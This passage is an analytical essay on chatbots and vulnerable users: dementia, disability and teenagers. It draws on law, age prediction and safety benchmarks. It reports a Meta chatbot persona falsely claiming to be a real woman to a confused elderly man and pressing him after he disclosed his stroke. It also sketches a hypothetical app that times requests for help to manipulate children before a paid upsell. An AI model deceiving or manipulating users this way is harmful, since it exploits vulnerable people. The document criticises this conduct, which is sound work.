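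Complaints were rarer among people with more severe impairment. One man with moderate impairment said the limited information would once have made him angry but was now "just right for me". All the evidence about the most severely impaired people comes from 14 other people, half of them doctors, who tend to favour safeguards. One of these informants said that a woman did whatever she was told and showed no sign of minding. Meng and colleagues rightly warn that silence may mean only that a person can no longer object.

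Some of the systems interrupted long conversations and suggested doing something else, but this would not have helped Bue because his conversation was short. An alert to Linda might have saved him, because she would have known what she was arguing against. But it would also have meant Meta reporting a grown man's private messages to his wife, which many people with mild impairment would object to. A rule against the chatbot claiming to be human or proposing meetings would have left his decisions to him and kept his messages private.

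Such a rule could still allow companionship, which some people value. Twelve of the 45 used chatbots for company, and one woman said it felt "like someone is accompanying me". Julie objected to the lie and Linda to the romance, but Linda could see a case for digital companions for people of her age with depression.

### Comforting untruths in dementia care

Carers tell people with dementia things that aren't true, and have argued for decades about whether they should. A typical case is a widow who asks every afternoon when her husband will be home. The carer can tell her that he died, say he is at work, or ask her about him.

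The argument for lying is that the truth may hurt her as if she were hearing it for the first time, and may do so again tomorrow. In a 2014 experiment that supports part of this argument, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel showed sad and happy film clips to people with Alzheimer's disease, who soon remembered little about the films but went on feeling sad or happy. The widow might therefore forget the news of the death but stay miserable. The experiment doesn't show that lying is the best way to spare her, because asking her about her husband might work just as well.

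The argument against lying to her is that she is still a person with a claim to the truth about her own life. The psychologist Tom Kitwood, whose work shaped modern dementia care, listed deception among the ways carers undermine a person's standing, often without malice. Lying also carries practical risks. She may learn the truth from a neighbour and stop trusting the carer, and a lie that keeps her quiet is convenient for busy staff whether or not she needs it.

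In a survey that Ian James and colleagues published in 2006, nearly all the care staff admitted to lying to residents. This shows how common lying is, but not that it helps. The views of people with dementia are more relevant. Day, James and colleagues interviewed a small group of them for a 2011 paper and found that they could accept lies told in a person's best interests, but worried about what happens when the person realises. In 2016 an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, advised carers to start as close to the truth as possible and move away from it only to avoid distress. That seems about right, and it means the lie about work should come after an attempt to talk about the husband.

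A similar dispute concerns Paro, a furry robot seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that robot pets can greatly benefit people only if they are mistaken about what the robots are, and that encouraging this mistake is wrong. Defenders reply that people can enjoy Paro as they would a doll, without believing it is alive, and that the comfort is worth having even if they do believe it.

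The largest trial suggests that the benefits are real but modest. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes (415 residents with dementia) to sessions with Paro, sessions with Paro's robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents given the working robot talked to it and looked at it more than those given the switched-off one, and they showed more pleasure than those who had usual care. Video recordings also showed less agitation than with usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire found no difference between the groups. The trial didn't test what residents believed, but the switched-off Paro also had some benefit, so part of the comfort probably comes from having something soft to hold, which requires no false belief.

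### A carer's untruth and a product's

If the widow's carer says her husband is at work, the carer is choosing not to correct her existing belief that he is alive. Bue, by contrast, had no false belief about Billie until Meta's product gave him one. He doubted what he was reading and wanted to check it, not to be comforted, and there is no sign that the truth would have done more than disappoint him.

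The carer also knows the widow, can see whether the lie calms her, and can stop if it doesn't. If the widow puts on her coat to meet her husband from work, the carer is there to notice. The persona kept sending flirtatious messages after Bue mentioned his stroke and his confusion, and nobody at Meta was watching when he left for the station. A relative or manager can question the carer about what she said, but Bue's relatives didn't know there was anyone to question.

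Motives also differ, though less clearly. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the chatbot rules reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. A persona that admits it isn't real may lose some users, so the company has a reason to lie that a good carer doesn't. However, care staff sometimes lie to save time, and a company may sincerely want to relieve loneliness.

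A harder case would be a woman with advanced dementia who is calmer each evening after talking to a program she believes is her sister. Correcting her every time might be cruel. By the Mental Health Foundation's standard, someone who knows her could reasonably decide not to correct her, after trying an honest version and finding that it upset her. That decision would apply only to her, and her carers could review it. It gives a company no reason to let a persona tell everyone who asks that it is human.

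### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Bue lived in New Jersey, so European law didn't protect him. But two bans in the EU's AI Act seem close to his case, and they had applied for about seven weeks when he set off. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a person's vulnerability. The table lists the elements of each ban and considers his case as if he had lived in Brussels.

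| Element | Which ban | In Bue's case |
|---|---|---|
| A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Both | Yes. Meta made the persona and ran it |
| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | (a) | Very probably. It claimed to be a real woman |
| The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | (b) | Debatable |
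| The objective or the effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour | Both | Yes. He set off for an apartment that didn't exist |
| This happens by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made | (a) | Probably. He was wrong about the one fact that mattered |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Both | Debatable |

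A subliminal technique works below awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. The chatbot didn't use one, but the ban also covers deception. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without any intention to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". The Act is therefore wider than the definition by Susser and colleagues, and Meta couldn't avoid the ban by showing that nobody had planned the reply. The second ban covers the effect of distorting behaviour as well as the objective, though some summaries, including one by EPR, mention only the objective.

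Bue's age and the lasting effects of his stroke would probably count as vulnerabilities even without a dementia diagnosis. It is less clear that the persona exploited them. It flirted with the Reuters reporter in much the same way, so Meta could argue that it took no special advantage of anyone. But Bue had disclosed his stroke and confusion in the chat, and the persona continued to press him. If most people take such flirting as a game but confused people take it as a genuine invitation, it arguably exploits their confusion even if it doesn't single them out. A court could go either way on exploitation, and the ban on deception fits the facts better.

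Death is obviously significant harm, so the other main dispute would be whether significant harm was reasonably likely. Sending a confused man of 76 into a city at night to find an imaginary apartment makes several serious harms reasonably likely, including getting lost, being robbed and falling. Meta could say that a false claim to be real isn't likely to make anyone fall in a car park, but that describes the risk too narrowly. The same message would have been harmless to most users, so the answer may depend on whether Meta should have expected to reach people like Bue, as it surely should have on a service with billions of users.

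The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) discuss a similar situation, in which a general-purpose chatbot may use manipulative and deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, its provider should take proportionate measures before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, transparency and user control. The provider must take feasible measures against reasonably foreseeable misbehaviour. The guidelines aren't binding. As Freshfields, a law firm, points out, they call for case-by-case assessment, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority.

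In July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation that adds new bans to Article 5. They took effect on 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* explains that the new bans cover apps that make fake nude images and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Someone in Bue's position would still have to rely on the two original bans.

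The label above Bue's chat is a weak defence for Meta because the persona contradicted it when he asked, even though a standing label would count as transparency under the guidelines. As a safeguard, Meta could feasibly have added a rule to its 200 pages of standards that a chatbot must never claim to be a real person when asked, or invite the user to meet it.

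## Special rules for users under 18

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Under these rules, ChatGPT shouldn't even imply to teenagers that it has feelings, whereas Meta's standards let a chatbot tell a confused man of 76 that it was a real woman. Four months before the update, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI. They claimed that ChatGPT's conversational warmth had encouraged their son to kill himself, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025).

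### What changes for a teenager

OpenAI commits to prioritising teenagers' safety, pointing them towards offline help, treating them as teenagers, and being open about the rules its models follow. In August 2026 it tightened the rules and launched a separate version of ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The main changes affect form, content and boundaries.

| | What changes for a teenager |
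|---|---|
| Form | No romantic language and no suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings or consciousness. Reminders that it is an AI and that it might be time for a break |
| Content | More encouragement to turn to people offline. Steps and questions where an adult would simply get the answer to a homework problem |
| Boundary | Limits on graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards |

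Suppose a user writes, "I want to lose 5 kilos before a party in three weeks. What should I eat?" ChatGPT might tell an adult: "That's faster than most doctors advise, and one or two kilos is more realistic. Here is a week of meals with slightly fewer calories than you probably eat now." It might tell a fourteen-year-old: "I won't give you a diet for losing weight fast, because you're still growing and it could make you ill. I can help you plan meals that fill you up. If your weight worries you, you could talk to the school nurse."

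Both replies are invented, but they show all three kinds of change. The teenager is refused a diet plan, is told about growth and the nurse, and gets shorter sentences. The refusal is paternalistic, but it is easier to defend than most because its reason applies to fourteen-year-olds and not to adults. A vaguer reply, such as "Every body is different, and balanced meals help you feel your best", would also withhold the diet plan, but a literal reader might not notice the refusal.

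The homework rule, which has little to do with safety, lets ChatGPT steer teenagers to Study Mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut. Study Mode offers guiding questions and checks of understanding instead of a solution. OpenAI cites research showing that retrieving and explaining material helps people remember it, and reports promising early results of its own without giving figures. Study Mode could suit many pupils, but a series of questions may be one more obstacle for a pupil with ADHD who can't get started, as with the "beneficial friction" that Ma and colleagues proposed for adults. A pupil with poor working memory may lose track of a problem spread over ten messages, and might do better with one worked example followed by a similar problem to try.

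### What other companies do

Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. According to Particle News, by December 2025 it was flagging chats in which users said they were under 18, and developing tools to detect minors from subtler cues so that it could disable their accounts. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, had judged the service an unacceptable risk for minors. Google lets teenagers use its Gemini chatbot, and younger children if a parent sets it up. Common Sense Media (2025) rated that arrangement high risk, partly because the teen version looked like the adult one with some safety features added.

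Excluding minors is the simplest rule to state, but a fourteen-year-old who lies about her age gets an adult product that isn't adapted for her. It helps if the adult product is already careful about relationships. When Common Sense Media tested Claude, Claude explained why it couldn't be a friend in any real sense and asked whether the tester had people who could be.

### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

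OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether each account belongs to someone under 18, and the estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in November 2026, lists some of the signals the model uses: general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The company hasn't disclosed how much weight each signal carries.

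When the system is unsure of a user's age or lacks information, it applies the teen version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If a new estimate moves an adult's account to the teen version, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. This is more notice than OpenAI promised for its safety router. To return to the adult version, the user sends a live selfie, a government ID or both to an outside company, Persona. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI then stops predicting the user's age.

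The system can mistake a minor for an adult, which removes the protections, or an adult for a minor, which restricts someone who should be free to choose. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be some 12 million young people. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often the system mistakes adults for minors. Choosing the teen version when a user's age is in doubt protects more minors but also restricts more adults.

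Even a low rate of the second error would affect many people, because most users are adults. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system misses 12% of them, 88 minors get the teen version. If it also misjudges 5% of the 900 adults (an invented figure), 45 adults get the teen version too, making up about a third of the people using it.

ChatGPT certainly misclassifies some adults as under 18. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from paying subscribers and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage subjects may trigger the mistake. It adds that the system occasionally analyses language. Some users said they would rather cancel than send a selfie.

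There seems to be no published evidence on whether disabled adults are more likely to be misjudged as minors. It is plausible, because an autistic woman of 40 might talk mostly about a children's cartoon, a man with ADHD might do his best work at two in the morning, and a man with an intellectual disability might write in short, simple sentences. The mistake would also be worse for them. Someone who has been called childish for years would have to prove his age, and the man with an intellectual disability may need help with the camera and the ID. OpenAI could test the system on volunteers with verified ages and publish the error rates for disabled and non-disabled adults.

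### What the benchmarks measure

The earliest of the recent tests mostly counted refusals. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models on 299 requests unsuitable for children, under four system prompts. It treated a higher refusal rate as better, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests for subtler failures, such as deepening a child's emotional dependence. Seven leading models were given 500 prompts, and their rates of unacceptable replies ranged from 2% to 58%. But only four of the benchmark's twelve categories involve a child using the chatbot. The rest cover people, often adults, who want help with harming children, so the overall score is a poor measure of how a model talks to a child. The benchmark also doesn't measure over-refusal. What counts as acceptable is partly a matter of opinion, since pairs of parents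 who judged the same replies agreed only 78% of the time.

Models score much higher on children's questions when they know that the user is a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on questions typical of children aged 7 to 11. Clues that a child was writing raised the scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, depending on the model or setting, and stating the age added another 9.9% to 30.4%. The further gain from stating the age is an argument for age prediction, despite its faults.

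In the most thorough test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. When a chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. They ran the whole test twice, with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

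| Failure rate | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The prompt worked well on emotional dependence, which it mentioned by name, but not at all on veiled references to suicide. As with masking advice in NDBench, the improvement came from an explicit instruction. An instruction can stop a chatbot from saying "I'll always be here for you", but it doesn't enable the chatbot to recognize a teenager's hints. Because the prompt combined the user's age with instructions, the test can't show what effect the age alone would have had.

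Without the prompt, the chatbots also enforced their limits less reliably when the teenager pushed back. Failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. A chatbot that refuses and then gives in teaches teenagers to keep asking, which is particularly bad for those who already find refusals hard to interpret.

A model simulated the teenagers, so real ones may behave differently. Clinicians rated the simulator "very realistic" in only 7 of 12 assessments, and another model scored the replies. Still, the 52% failure rate on indirect suicide risk is far too high to attribute to unnatural teenage slang.

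*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models and found that the more interactive ones tended to be less age-appropriate (a correlation of −0.48). None of these benchmarks seems to test whether models treat autistic children, or children with ADHD or an intellectual disability, differently from other children of the same age.

### A robot that asks for help

A reply can pass all these tests and still influence a child in ways she doesn't notice. In *Can You Help Me?*, Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 100 children aged six to ten in the Chicago area play a game with a small robot called Misty. The child and the robot took turns looking for gold on separate grids. Four times, the robot announced that its camera was disconnected or that it didn't know which square to pick.

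The researchers randomly assigned the children to four versions of the robot. Each version either guessed or asked, "Can you help me?", and either reported the problem plainly or added that it felt scared or stressed. The children then rated how close they felt to the robot on a scale from 0 to 3.

| What the robot did | Average closeness |
|---|---|
| Reported the problem plainly and guessed | 2.40 |
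| Reported the problem plainly and asked for help | 2.32 |
| Expressed fear or stress and guessed | 2.06 |
| Expressed fear or stress and asked for help | 2.56 |

Children trusted the robot more when it asked for help, whether or not it expressed emotion (2.72 against 2.43, p = .010). They also felt closer to the emotional robot that asked for help than to the one that didn't (p = .011), but the difference in closeness between the emotional and the plain request could be due to chance. Perhaps the request made the robot more likeable, or perhaps children feel less close to a robot that complains and then ignores them. They were keener to play again with the robot that made the emotional request than with the one that made the plain request, although the evidence is fairly weak (p = .045).

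The children trusted the robot more for asking for help with a fault that was staged, and the trust ratings included how honest they thought it was. But a robot with a broken camera could truthfully use the same words, probably with the same effect.

An assistant could therefore influence a child without stating anything false. Suppose a reading app can't make out a word in a girl's handwriting and asks, "I can't read this word. Can you help me?" That is true and harmless. Then suppose the company learns that children trust the app more after helping it, and has it save these questions until just before it recommends a paid lesson. Every sentence is still true, but the girl can't tell why the recommendation appeals to her. This would be manipulation even under Susser and colleagues' narrow definition, because the company intends the influence, hides it and exploits a child's readiness to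 help.

The experiment doesn't show that the trick would work. Children who had helped the robot were no more likely than the others to fetch its charging pad at the end, and nobody tested whether they would follow its advice. The children also spent only about 15 minutes with the robot.

OpenAI's ban on implying feelings would rule out "This makes me so scared" but still allow the plain request for help, which was enough to raise trust. Telling children that the robot has no feelings might not help much, because those who heard the emotional lines didn't think it had more emotional ability than the other children did. A better rule would let an assistant ask a child for help only when it needs the answer. Removing the commercial motive also helps, and OpenAI doesn't currently show teenagers ads, according to its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

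### Laws on replies and reminders

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning those that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, and leaves out bots that only do customer service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI;
- remind them at least every three hours, in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
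- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

For users of any age, the company must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring people at risk to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

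Because the rule uses the word "knows," a fourteen-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult may get none of the reminders, and it is unclear whether a prediction that someone is probably 15 counts as knowledge. New York avoids this problem by requiring its notices for users of all ages.

The three-hour reminder may help a teenager with ADHD who loses track of time, if its wording is concrete: "You have been chatting for three hours. I am a computer program. Stop now and get a drink." This tells her what to do, whereas "Consider taking a break" is easy to ignore.

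Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under its preamble, companies should take account of age and disability when a product is meant for people who are vulnerable because of either. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. In the United States, Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) mentions a proposed Senate bill to ban chatbots for minors. Neither SB 243 nor the EU's transparency rule requires a chatbot to make clear that it has refused a request, although young users may need this as much as they need a break.

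### Privacy, information and uneven development

For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, parents can link their account to a teenager's and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but they can't read the conversations. They may get a limited alert about possible self-harm or an eating disorder. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that the parent is notified.

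There is a strong case for alerting a parent when a child is in immediate danger and the parent is nearby, but the prospect of an alert may stop the child from mentioning the danger at all. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that a professional will tell their parents what they disclose. "Talk to your parents" is bad advice when a parent is the danger, and "talk to a trusted adult" may be too vague for someone who takes words literally. It is better to ask, "Is there a teacher, an aunt or a school nurse you feel safe with?" ChatGPT could also explain the alert rule in advance: "If I think you might hurt yourself, OpenAI may alert your mum. She won't see this chat."

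Teenagers also need information, and those who don't learn from friends can need it more. For example, an autistic boy of 16 might want to practise asking a classmate to a film. ChatGPT may well refuse to play the classmate because of the ban on romantic role play. It could still suggest what to say, explain that "maybe, I'm quite busy" usually means no, and advise him to ask only once. A rule that also blocked this advice would protect him very little, and he would have to learn from embarrassing mistakes.

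A single set of rules for ages 13 to 17 treats a seventeen-year-old like a child who has just left primary school. Researchers also divide childhood at different ages. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) separates ages 7 to 12 from 13 to 17, while Arif and colleagues stop at 11. Young people within any age band also differ widely. A seventeen-year-old with an intellectual disability may understand a warning less well than a typical ten-year-old, and an autistic fourteen-year-old may know more about medicines than his teachers but miss a friend's sarcasm.

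For medical treatment, English law handles this better than a fixed age limit would. Since the Gillick case in 1985, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she understands enough about what it involves, so the answer depends on the child and the decision. A chatbot can't assess a child's understanding that carefully. *SaplingGuard* (2026) proposes a safety filter that adapts to several features of an adolescent's profile, but a company using it would have to collect more information about a child to protect her. If the chatbot asked "What will happen if you take two of these?" before explaining a medicine, her answer would reveal what she understands without the company building a profile.

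At 18, a user can lose the teen protections and the link to a parent's account. For most people that is right, and a diagnosis is no reason to keep an adult in the teen version. But someone with an intellectual disability understands no more on her 18th birthday than she did the day before. OpenAI lets adults turn some protections back on, including the sensitive-content filter and parental controls. A message in easy language could offer her that choice a week ahead: "You will be 18 on Friday. ChatGPT will change. It may show you more violent or sexual things. Do you want to keep the filter? You can change your mind later."
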